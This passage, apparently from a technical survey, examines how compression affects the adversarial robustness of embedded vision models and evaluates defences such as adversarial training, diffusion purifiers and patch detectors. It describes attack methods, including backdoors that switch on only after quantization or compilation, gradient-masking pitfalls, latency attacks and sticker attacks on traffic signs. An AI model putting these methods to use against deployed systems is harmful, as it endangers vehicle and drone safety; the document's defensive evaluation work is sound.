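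Quantization stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. The usual formula is q = round(x/s) + z, where x is the original number, s is the step between neighbouring values, z is the whole number that represents zero, and q is the stored value. Eight bits give 256 possible values, so a range from −1 to 1 has 255 steps of 2/255, or about 0.0078. With z = 0, a weight of 0.5 becomes round(63.75) = 64, which represents 0.502. The rounding error is at most half a step, about 0.0039. Numbers from 0 to 2 have the same step, but z = −128 shifts them to use all 256 values.

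Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks ten million weights from 40 to 10 megabytes. Using fewer bits saves more memory but rounds more coarsely. Over the same range, the largest error is about 0.067 with 4 bits and 0.33 with 2 bits. Engineers can round a network after training (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training). Many designers have to quantize. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking TinyML* that most accelerator chips for TinyML run only quantized networks.

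Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Suppose a layer has 64 filters, each responding to one visual pattern. Removing the 32 least useful filters halves the layer's work and the input to the next layer. Engineers can instead set individual weights to zero throughout the network, which often preserves accuracy better, but many chips still spend time multiplying by the zeros.

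Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. A training photograph might be labelled only "cable", while the large network outputs "cable 0.90, branch 0.09, bird 0.01". The small network also learns from those scores that this cable looks a little like a branch. Savva and colleagues used distillation to make GuardAI's image purifier over 85% smaller.

An early-exit network has extra outputs partway through its layers, and it stops as soon as one of them reaches a set confidence threshold. If 80% of images exit after 10 milliseconds and the rest take the full 30, the average is 14 milliseconds, but the slowest case is still 30.

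### What compression does to robustness

Savva and colleagues, citing two studies, warn that adversarial training loses much of its effect when 32-bit weights are converted to 8-bit integers. *Evaluation of Model Quantization Method on Vitis-AI for Mitigating Adversarial Examples* (Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino, 2023) found a large loss, but its preliminary experiments traced the loss to a brief retraining after rounding, which is meant to reduce rounding errors and uses only clean images. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that quantization, pruning and clustering generally reduced robustness. Combining them did no more damage than using one alone, and some techniques could improve resistance to small manipulations.

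Other measurements suggest that part of the loss has little to do with attacks. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, compared three versions of an adversarially trained image classifier:

| Version | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Quantization-aware training | 71.8% | 68.6% |
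| Quantized after training | 65.3% | 62.9% |

Quantizing after training lowered accuracy by 13 points on clean images and about 12 under attack. The network had become worse at its task in general, but adversarial training still protected its remaining accuracy. In such a case, better quantization would help more than a new defence. The absolute figures are probably too optimistic, though, because a strong attack usually lowers an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy by much more than four points.

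In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) even found that quantization helped. They tested three small networks for microcontrollers against ten attacks. The 8-bit versions were generally more robust than the 16-bit ones, which were more robust than the 32-bit originals. Defences added during training also kept working after quantization. Costa and Pinto quantized finished networks, apparently without the clean retraining that Fukuda and colleagues blame. This may explain part of the disagreement.

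They also found that rounding weakens small manipulations and amplifies larger ones. With a step of 0.0078, a change of 0.002 disappears about three times in four, while a change of 0.006 grows to a full step about as often. Whether quantization helps can therefore depend on the strength of the attack tested.

### Why rounding can look like a defence

Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Rounding replaces a smooth curve with flat steps separated by jumps. The gradient is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, so the attacker can no longer use it to decide how to change the pixels.

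Some attackers estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and watching the output. If they change a value by 0.001 and the model rounds to steps of 0.0078, the rounded value stays the same about seven times in eight, and the slope appears to be zero. Otherwise, the value jumps a full step, and the slope appears about eight times too steep. This effect is called gradient masking. The attack fails because its gradient estimates are unreliable, but manipulated images that would fool the model still exist.

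Huckelberry and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. The table lists the accuracy of a small image classifier under four attacks. The first three results are from Costa and Pinto's tests. Without an attack, accuracy was 84.8% to 88.3%.

| Attack | How it works | 32-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Estimates the gradient from small changes | 24.7% | 87.5% |
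| Square | Tries random squares and watches the confidence scores | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Boundary | Starts with a misread image and moves it towards the original | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Transfer | Computes manipulations on an unquantized copy | 40.2% | 38.0% |

The boundary attack, which needs neither gradients nor confidence scores, defeated both versions of the model, so a tester who used only ZOO would wrongly conclude that the 8-bit version was immune. The boundary attack needed larger changes to fool the 8-bit version, up to 8% of the brightness range instead of 1%. Rounding may therefore offer some real protection against barely visible manipulation, though the attack may also just have searched less efficiently.

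For the transfer attack, Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 images to the quantized model and used its answers to train a copy with ordinary 32-bit weights. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of images, which was enough for the attack to work. The queries would take half an hour on the fastest of three microcontrollers, so a thief with a captured device could easily run them. The attack harmed the 32-bit model almost as much as the quantized one, although they describe the weakness as specific to quantized hardware. Its success also depended on the task, and it lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points on a model that only detects whether a person is present.

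Adversarial patches, which are visible patterns placed in a scene, survive rounding more easily because they change pixels by many steps at once. A patch that Guesmi and colleagues made using one 32-bit network fooled a different 32-bit network 84% of the time and a 2-bit version of that second network 75% of the time. The effect of rounding also depends on the network's architecture. At 8 bits, another type of patch's success rate fell by two percentage points on ResNet-56 but by 54 on VGG-16.

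Attacks also carry over to pruned networks. *Understanding the Interactions between Adversarial Attacks and Neural Network Compression* (2019) found that manipulated images made on an unpruned model were only marginally less effective on a moderately pruned one. An attacker's copy of the model therefore doesn't have to match the compressed version exactly. If robustness seems to rise sharply after compression, the tester should first check whether the attack is at fault by trying one that doesn't depend on the deployed model's gradients.

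### Backdoors that conversion switches on

An attacker can also build a backdoor that works only after compression. In the 8-bit example, every weight between about 0.498 and 0.506 rounds to the same stored value. A malicious supplier can adjust weights within such ranges so that the full-precision model behaves normally but the rounded one responds to a hidden trigger. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain threat, since the customer activates the backdoor by quantizing a model that seemed harmless.

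*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced an earlier attack of this kind. The model classified about 83% of clean images correctly at 32 bits, and at 8 bits the attack's trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

The person converting the model can also be malicious, even if the supplier is honest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, inserted a backdoor just by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down. The trigger worked nearly 100% of the time in most tests, with negligible loss of accuracy.

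Compilation can have the same effect even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. To save time, a compiler may replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal on paper, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the results can differ slightly, by less than a millionth. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed models that amplify such differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, it worked every time, while the answers to clean images did not change. The attack also worked with TensorRT, the Nvidia compiler engineers commonly use for Jetson computers.

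The same team examined 100 popular models that nobody had deliberately altered, and in 31 of them found patterns that made the compiled version give a different answer from the original. This is limited cause for alarm because the researchers searched for images on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so a tiny difference could change the result, and it would be hard to reproduce such an image exactly with a camera.

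The main remedy is to test the exact file that will go on the device, using the target chip and the final compiler settings. In one experiment, a backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and processor but only at chance level with five others. A test on a developer's desktop could easily miss such a backdoor.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss a backdoor even on the right chip, because the model handles clean images normally. The tests also have to search the converted model for triggers. This is difficult because compression can break backdoor defences, as *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found. Developers can reduce the risk by getting models from suppliers they trust and doing the conversion themselves. Retraining helps only partly. In two compiled models that sorted images into ten classes, it cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%, compared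 with 10% by chance.

### Attacks that make the answer late

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging attacks that delay an answer by measuring slack, the deadline minus the system's finishing time. Negative slack means a missed deadline. *Can't Slow me Down* reports attacks that cut an object detector on a Jetson Orin NX to 13 frames a second, or 77 milliseconds per frame. At that speed, the inspection drone, which has a 33-millisecond limit, would have a slack of −44 milliseconds.

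Delays also build up if the software processes every frame in order. By the fourth frame, the drone would be acting on an image 0.2 seconds old, which exceeds its 0.17-second braking allowance. Discarding old frames prevents the backlog, though each answer still takes 77 milliseconds.

Early-exit networks are an obvious target because an attacker can alter an image so that no early output reaches the confidence needed to stop. *A Panda?* (2020) found that such attacks removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits and that adversarial training gave limited protection. It also reported a 1.5- to 5-fold delay when a small device ran the first layers and sent difficult images to the cloud. Gu and colleagues point out that this ratio compares the added delay with the time the attacker spends on each image, rather than with normal operation. Average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds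 on one dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on the other.

*DefQ* (2023) proposes a lightweight defence that rounds the camera's input more coarsely. Such a defence also needs testing for gradient masking. A safety-critical system should still have time to run the whole network on every frame. In the earlier example, an attack could then raise the average time from 14 to 30 milliseconds without causing a missed deadline.

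Object detectors have a different weak point, the step that removes duplicate boxes. It may have to compare every pair, so 100 boxes need up to 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need up to about 50 million. *Can't Slow me Down* used adversarial training to suppress false boxes, which brought the detector back to 43 frames a second but reduced accuracy on clean images. On a standard 100-point score, one detector fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on general photographs and from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving scenes. A carmaker would need strong evidence of the threat before accepting the loss on driving scenes.

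*Latency NMS Attacks* disputes that evidence, finding that attacks on duplicate removal had very limited effects in realistic deployments. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered seven hardware platforms and 15 detectors, and attacks tuned to one detector did not work on others. The study also concluded that when duplicate removal runs on a graphics processor, attackers could not produce enough boxes to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. This is reassuring for many systems, but it does not show that a drone with 33 milliseconds to process each frame is safe.

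Capping the number of boxes that enter duplicate removal is a defence that needs fewer computing resources. A cap on only the final detections does not protect this computationally intensive step. Gu and colleagues report that one popular detector passes on at most 25,000 boxes and a later version at most 8,000. The lower cap cuts the largest possible number of comparisons to about a tenth. But if the cap is too low, the detector may miss real objects in a crowded scene.

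The tracker needs its own limit because false objects can accumulate in it. One attack on a Jetson AGX Orin raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds. Tracking that slow would leave the inspection drone only 27 milliseconds for everything else it has to do before braking.

### Harden, compress, harden again, re-test

The safest order is to harden the full-precision model, compress it, harden the compressed version and then test the finished file. The second hardening matters because a final round of training on clean images can undo the first. *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks* (2024) found that compressed models retrained on manipulated images could perform about as well as uncompressed models trained adversarially from the start.

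Robust quantization-aware training exposes the network to manipulated images while simulating the rounding. Fukuda and colleagues developed a version of it and ran the model on a small evaluation board. In the comparison by Guesmi and colleagues, adversarial training with simulated rounding gave 68.6% accuracy under attack, almost six points more than quantizing after training. Costa and Pinto note that training-based defences add no work on the device, so this one uses none of the drone's 33 milliseconds.

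The protection may still not extend to attacks left out of the training. Guesmi and colleagues trained a quantized model on patches and cut their success rate to 41%, but patches made for a bit width not included in the training succeeded 71% of the time. The final test therefore needs attacks not used in training, including transferred images and new patches. It must also record the processing time of the slowest frame, not just the average. Engineers should repeat the test whenever they change the weights, the bit width, the compiler or the chip.

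## Hardening the model against manipulated inputs

Testing a model with new attacks is only useful if the attacks are strong. An attack on an image classifier is an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the small change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. It is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when the model is wrong. The bound ε limits how much each pixel can change, which keeps the change hard to see. Researchers often allow 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

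The standard way to solve this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker uses the gradient to move every pixel value a small step, perhaps two levels, in the harmful direction, then moves any value that has crossed the bound back to it. They repeat this, often 20 to 200 times. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step.

In GuardAI's tests, Pikoulis and colleagues attacked an unprotected classifier that correctly labelled 93.8% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share it still got right under attack, was 12.5% against FGSM and zero against PGD.

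An attacker usually needs control of the device's software to add pixel noise of this kind, but needs only a printer to make an adversarial patch. They can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the image. The patch also has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated views. This technique, called expectation over transformation (EOT), also works against randomised defences.

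### Stickers on real traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The printed signs consistently misled the car in real driving conditions, but the result may not apply to other systems.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each attack uses stickers to hide a sign from the car. Carmakers keep their recognition models secret, so the researchers used two public detectors to design the stickers, hoping they would also fool the cars. Some cars recognise only stop signs or only speed limits, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers tried each one three times.

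Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three trials. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers when those attacks were transferred to an unfamiliar model. Laboratory results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two stickers that worked.

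The low average is only partly reassuring. An attacker can choose the car, rent one and try stickers until one works. Three failures are also weak evidence about any single combination, since a sticker that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers tested at 5 mph, in sunshine, on a rooftop car park. At road speed a car has the sign in view for less time, which could help the attacker.

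Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute after it disappeared, and cleared it only once they had driven past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten independent moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign throughout on only 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign has to be detected only once, so a 10% chance at each of the ten moments lets it succeed on 65% of drives.

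Wang and colleagues calculated that memory could cut the success rates of some hiding attacks from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even if the attacker knows the model. But memory can't be the main reason the stickers failed in the team's road tests. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that the stickers fooled has it. Differences between the cars' models and the public detectors probably mattered more, and an attacker who has copied a model from a stolen device avoids that problem.

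The inspection drone could use memory in the same way. After recognising a pylon once, it could keep avoiding that position even if a pattern hides the pylon in later frames. But a false obstacle would then persist too, and could make the drone brake or swerve unnecessarily.

### Grey squares on aerial photographs

Pikoulis and colleagues also tested patches on aerial images from VisDrone, a public set of drone footage. They placed each patch digitally on or near the objects the detector was meant to find. Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 1, combining how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct.

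| Patch | Size in pixels | Average precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.993 | – |
| Random colours | 64 × 64 | 0.178 | 47.2% |
| Plain grey | 64 × 64 | 0.165 | 57.7% |
| Plain white | 32 × 32 | 0.356 | 30.3% |
| Checkerboard | 32 × 32 | 0.343 | 43.4% |

Pikoulis and colleagues conclude that a successful attack may not need a sophisticated pattern. A simpler explanation for their results is that the patches covered the objects. None of the patterns was optimised to mislead the detector, and the most effective was a plain grey square. Cars and people seen from the air often occupy few pixels, so a patch 64 pixels wide can hide one completely, and a human would miss it too.

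The comparison between patterns is also hard to interpret, because the larger patches were rotated and shifted at random while the smaller ones were not. A better test would use the grey square as a control. If an optimised patch of the same size in the same place lowered precision much further, the difference would measure the attack's effect. Placing patches beside an object would also help, because they couldn't hide it. Rossolini, Abbasi and colleagues report in *Research on Trustworthy and Secure AI at the RETIS Lab, SSSUP* that altered content far from an object, such as an adversarial billboard beside a road, can still make a model misread the object.

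GuardAI plans to test optimised patches next. The current results can't show how well a defence works against adversarial patches, but they still matter for safety because a tarpaulin or a dirty lens can hide an object without an attacker.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, give the usual formula, in which θ stands for the model's weights:

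minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(θ, x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of training images, the computer first finds the most harmful changes it can, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered images right. If PGD takes ten steps, each adjustment takes about eleven times the normal computation. The developer does this extra computation once, in a data centre, and the device does no extra work.

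Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, list three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies of 65–66%, compared with zero for an undefended one. Their accuracy on clean images was 87.5–88.6%, compared with 94.8% for the undefended classifier, so their error rate was more than twice as high, at about 12% instead of about 5%.

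Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of image changes used in training. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked an adversarially trained classifier that was also defended by cleaning each image first. They used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels instead of ordinary pixel noise, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0.78%.

### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

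A certified defence proves that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer to a particular image. The proof covers every attack that stays below that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The most practical method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The device makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, the guarantee covers every change up to the radius

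R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes to pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives √3 = 1.73. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even a single fully changed pixel, let alone a patch.

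Smoothing is also slow. Kassis and colleagues note that it needs thousands of noisy copies per image. At 20 milliseconds per copy, 1,000 copies take 20 seconds, during which the inspection drone flies 300 metres. Processing copies in parallel would help, but a Jetson has little spare capacity.

Other certified methods calculate how far a change in the input could spread through the network. Rossolini and colleagues say that the computation needed for such formal verification limits its use in real time. Their laboratory instead studies networks that estimate, during inference, the smallest input change that would alter the current answer. If that margin is too small, the device can reject the answer and switch to safer behaviour. This suits a drone better than waiting for a proof, but a wide margin against pixel noise is little evidence of robustness to patches.

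### How VisionGuard cleans an image

GuardAI's image purifier, VisionGuard, uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove random noise from images.

The purifier first adds noise to the possibly manipulated image x:

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × random noise

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the purifier adds more noise. The noise masks the attacker's small changes, but too much also destroys the content of the image. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many steps and ideally produces a similar image without the manipulation.

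The standard procedure can take up to 1,000 steps, each of which removes a little noise and then adds a little fresh randomness. VisionGuard instead uses DDIM, which estimates the finished image at each step and jumps to a much less noisy version without adding new randomness. This can cut the number of steps to as few as 30 without retraining the network.

GuardAI then distils the network into a smaller one, which it trains further on clean images to recover some of the lost quality. The distilled network for high-resolution images has 20 million parameters, down from 114 million.

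Pikoulis and colleagues timed each version on a Jetson Xavier NX using photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. They also measured how often a classifier still correctly identified whether the person was smiling. The distances are based on an assumed drone speed of 15 m/s.

| Purifier | Time per image | Distance flown | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
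| Standard diffusion | 214.4 s | 3.2 km | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| VisionGuard | 7.6 s | 114 m | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 3.1 s | 47 m | 87.2% | 74.3% |

The distilled version is 68 times faster than standard diffusion on the Jetson, but still almost 100 times too slow for a drone that has 33 milliseconds per frame. Even on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres, it takes 196 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, it takes 137 milliseconds on the Jetson. VisionGuard could check photographs that aren't needed immediately, such as an inspection image of a cracked insulator, but it can't currently protect the model that keeps the drone away from the pylon.

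GuardAI plans to try purification in a single step, which may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) cut a DDIM purifier from 100 steps to one. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%. If the distilled VisionGuard's 3.1 seconds cover 30 steps, one step would take roughly 0.1 seconds, which is still three times the deadline but down from 100 times.

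Purification can also damage ordinary images. On AID, a set of aerial photographs sorted by type of scene, VisionGuard raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 63.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.1% to 70.9%. At these rates, purifying every image reduces the total number of errors only if attackers have manipulated more than about a fifth of them. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious, but an attacker will choose the moment when an error does the most harm. However, errors on clean images can also happen near a pylon, and VisionGuard makes them more than twice as common.

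### Does the protection survive a stronger attack?

The robust accuracies for CelebA-HQ were measured with an attack that combines EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which is used when a defence's gradients are difficult to compute. The attacker runs the real purifier on the image but calculates the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler function, often one that leaves the image unchanged.

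Pikoulis and colleagues attribute VisionGuard's advantage over standard diffusion to its deterministic process, which they say "masks the gradient landscape" and makes the BPDA approximation ineffective. But gradient masking is a reason to distrust the result, as it was with rounding in quantized models. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on obscured gradients. Their new attacks, including BPDA, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

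One warning sign they list is a single-step attack that does more damage than a repeated one. PGD takes many small steps where FGSM takes one, so it should be at least as harmful. It was more harmful to GuardAI's undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, but with VisionGuard, robust accuracy was 68.5% against FGSM and 82.4% against PGD. On the aerial images, it was 60.2% against FGSM and 63.0% against PGD. Either the gradients were misleading, or the researchers computed these attacks on the classifier alone and purified the images afterwards. In both cases, the higher figures don't measure what an attacker who knows about VisionGuard could achieve.

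Other researchers have tested similar purifiers with better gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared BPDA with attacks that follow the gradient through the purifier or a shortened version of it. DiffPure is the standard diffusion purifier, GDMP and ADP are related methods, and DISCO cleans images without a diffusion model. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

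| Purifier | Against BPDA | Against the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues found almost the same drop for DiffPure, from 81.4% to 45.8%. For DDIM, the deterministic procedure that VisionGuard uses, they measured a robust accuracy of only 41.2%. DDIM was thus slightly weaker than the random procedure in their test, whereas GuardAI found it 23 points stronger. This disagreement makes it more likely that GuardAI's gain comes from the choice of attack.

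Liu and colleagues tested a DDIM purifier against an attacker who knew the random numbers it would use, as someone could by learning the seed of its random-number generator. The purifier lost almost all of its resistance. They conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness hides the best direction of attack, and that they can be weak at removing the manipulation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% robust accuracy in this kind of test.

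An attacker can also retry a failed attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing a random defence once per image underestimates this risk. An attacker targeting a drone gets repeated attempts automatically, because the drone's camera captures nearly the same scene ten times in a third of a second.

Kassis and colleagues combined repeated attempts with exact gradients. Storing every step of the purification takes too much memory, so their software keeps only the intermediate images and recomputes each step when it needs the gradient. They found errors in earlier programs that used this method, including rounding that made the recomputed steps differ from the originals. When a single failure in ten purifications counted as a success for the attacker, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy was 36.9% with an earlier program and 17.2% with correct gradients.

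Taking a majority vote over ten purified copies raised this to 39.5% but took ten times the computation. The smooth, low-frequency attack that had defeated adversarial training also defeated the vote, leaving DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on larger photographs. Kassis and colleagues limited the attack's changes by how visible they are to people rather than by a fixed number of brightness levels per pixel, so the result shows a different weakness, not just a better search for attacks within the same limit.

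Slower purifiers have done better. Wesego and Rooshenas adjust the image repeatedly until a diffusion model rates it as natural, using several noise levels at once. In their tests, standard diffusion purifiers scored zero against the low-frequency attack, while a version of their method that also models the attacker's changes scored 90.1%. That test used only 64 images, repeated three times, and the method can't be relied on until outsiders have tried to break it. It also takes more time per image, as Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge, and time is the scarcest resource on a drone.

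VisionGuard may still help against attackers who have no copy of the system. But someone who captures a drone gets both the purifier and the classifier. Against an attacker with that knowledge, adversarial training currently looks like the better choice for a small device. In the comparison by Wesego and Rooshenas, it kept 65–66% accuracy while DiffPure kept 51%, and it added no computation during inference.

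### Purifiers short enough for a vehicle

GuardAI also has smaller purifiers based on deep unrolling. An engineer writes the cleaning task as an optimisation problem and finds a procedure that solves it by repeating a few steps. They then fix the number of repetitions and turn each one into a layer of a network. Training adjusts details such as how strongly each layer filters the image. The network can be small because the engineer has already built in much of what it would otherwise have to learn.

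LightPure applies this to road images from a car's camera. It looks for a cleaned image Xr that minimises

½‖Xn − Xr‖² + λR(Xr) + γQ(Xr)

where Xn is the manipulated image. The first part keeps the result close to what the camera recorded. R is small when the image has natural-looking details, which a compact network judges, and Q is small when the image has little fine texture. The numbers λ and γ set the balance between them.

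Each layer first mixes the camera image with the current estimates. It then uses a wavelet transform to split the image into coarse shapes and fine details, and shrinks the details. With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a detail of strength 0.01 disappears and one of 0.50 becomes 0.48. Finally, a small network restores edges and textures that the shrinking weakened.

Pikoulis and colleagues tested LightPure with YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable area and lane lines. LightPure adds less than 0.5% to YOLOP's parameter count and improved its score under attack by up to 167% for the drivable area and 27% for lane lines. These gains are relative. A 167% rise could take a score from 10 to 27 points or from 30 to 80, so judging whether a car could drive safely requires the final score.

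LightPure runs at 17 frames a second, or 59 milliseconds per frame. Pikoulis and colleagues don't name the processor in their description, so this speed isn't directly comparable with VisionGuard's times on the Jetson. LightPure alone would exceed the inspection drone's 33-millisecond limit, even before the drone starts looking for obstacles.

The attacks in these tests targeted YOLOP without accounting for the purifier. LightPure is an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers, so an attacker with a copy could compute its gradient far more easily than a diffusion model's. LightPure also assumes that manipulation consists mainly of fine detail. Smooth changes like those of Kassis and colleagues might therefore pass through it almost untouched, so GuardAI's planned adaptive attacks should include them.

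DU-AP uses the same approach for lidar. Many lidar networks first convert the measured points into a flat image of distances, with one row per laser and one column per direction. DU-AP cleans this image and encourages neighbouring directions to have similar distances. It treats the first and last columns as neighbours, because a spinning lidar ends its turn where it began.

GuardAI installed DU-AP in a demonstration vehicle with a Jetson Orin and a 16-laser sensor, which makes this the most realistic of these purifier tests. DU-AP recovered much of the accuracy lost under attack and added less than 1% to the size of the network it protects. In the vehicle test, however, the researchers took the network's own output on clean data as the correct answer, so the test shows how well DU-AP restores the network's normal behaviour, including any mistakes.

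The attack also changed the flat image directly. Pikoulis and colleagues found that this does more damage than moving the original points, because converting the points to an image removes some of the manipulation. This makes the test harder for DU-AP, but it assumes the attacker has access to the vehicle's software. An attacker at the roadside would have to create the false distances with lasers or objects.

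Savva and colleagues describe a third unrolled network, which turns the sparse measurements of a cheap lidar into a denser image. Most methods remove false points in a separate, later step, but GuardAI's network removes them while it fills in the image. It has 0.2 million parameters, compared with 50 million in a comparable large network, and processes an image in 2.5 milliseconds. If the inspection drone's computer could match this speed, it would have most of its time left for other work.

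The network reduced errors in a vehicle's estimated position by up to 58% on data from a 15-minute drive through San Francisco. This is good evidence that it helps with poor sensors, but not that it stops an attacker, who would try to place false points where they look like part of a real object.

### Finding and removing a patch

Purifiers for faint noise aren't designed for adversarial patches, which are bold patterns placed on objects such as signs or pylons. GuardAI's SaliSAM looks for the patch and paints over it. This method relies on the patch needing to dominate the model's attention to work.

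SaliSAM runs the image through the detector and marks the regions that cause unusually strong responses inside the network. In parallel, a general-purpose model called Segment Anything divides the image into separate shapes. SaliSAM then removes the shapes that overlap with the marked regions and fills the gaps to match their surroundings. The method doesn't require training on examples of patches.

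Pikoulis and colleagues compared it with Saliuitl, an earlier method, on photographs of people (INRIA) and of everyday objects (Pascal VOC). The recovery rate is the share of successfully attacked images that the defence repaired.

| Attack | INRIA, SaliSAM | INRIA, Saliuitl | VOC, SaliSAM | VOC, Saliuitl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 85.8% | 78.1% | 56.3% | 46.2% |
| Two patches | 81.6% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 38.7% |
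| Triangular patch | 88.9% | 85.1% | 74.9% | 70.9% |
| Several objects | 78.5% | 76.4% | 36.8% | 28.5% |

SaliSAM did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but its results varied widely. Almost two-thirds of the attacks involving several objects in everyday scenes still succeeded. The tests also used YOLOv2, a much older detector than the one in GuardAI's aerial tests.

SaliSAM sometimes removes things that belong in the picture. It caused wrong predictions on 1.0% of clean INRIA images and 2.4% of clean VOC images, compared with 0% and 1.2% for Saliuitl. At 30 frames a second, 1% is about one bad frame every three seconds. A drone that tracks obstacles across frames could tolerate a single bad frame, but if SaliSAM mistakes a pylon for a patch, it will probably do so in the next frame as well.

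SaliSAM currently processes every image, attacked or not, and Segment Anything is a large model for a drone to run. Pikoulis and colleagues plan to add a quick check so that the full procedure runs only when an image appears to contain a patch. They also want to restrict Segment Anything to suspicious regions and try smaller versions of it. Whether SaliSAM can be used in flight will depend on its speed on a Jetson.

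Rossolini and colleagues' laboratory has built patch detectors designed for embedded computers with strict deadlines. The detectors look for the same sign, unusually strong activity in the network's inner layers, and can mask the suspicious area. The laboratory has also developed CARLA-GeAR, a tool that places adversarial billboards in simulated streets, and used it to test existing defences, many of which still had problems in complex driving scenes.

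An attacker who knows about these detectors could design a patch that fools the model while keeping its internal activity near normal. That restriction might make the patch weaker or larger, which would help the defender, but only tests with such patches can show how much. A plain grey sheet covering the pylon may cause no unusual activity at all, and even if SaliSAM finds the sheet, filling the gap can't reveal the pylon behind it.

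## Checking one sensor or prediction against another

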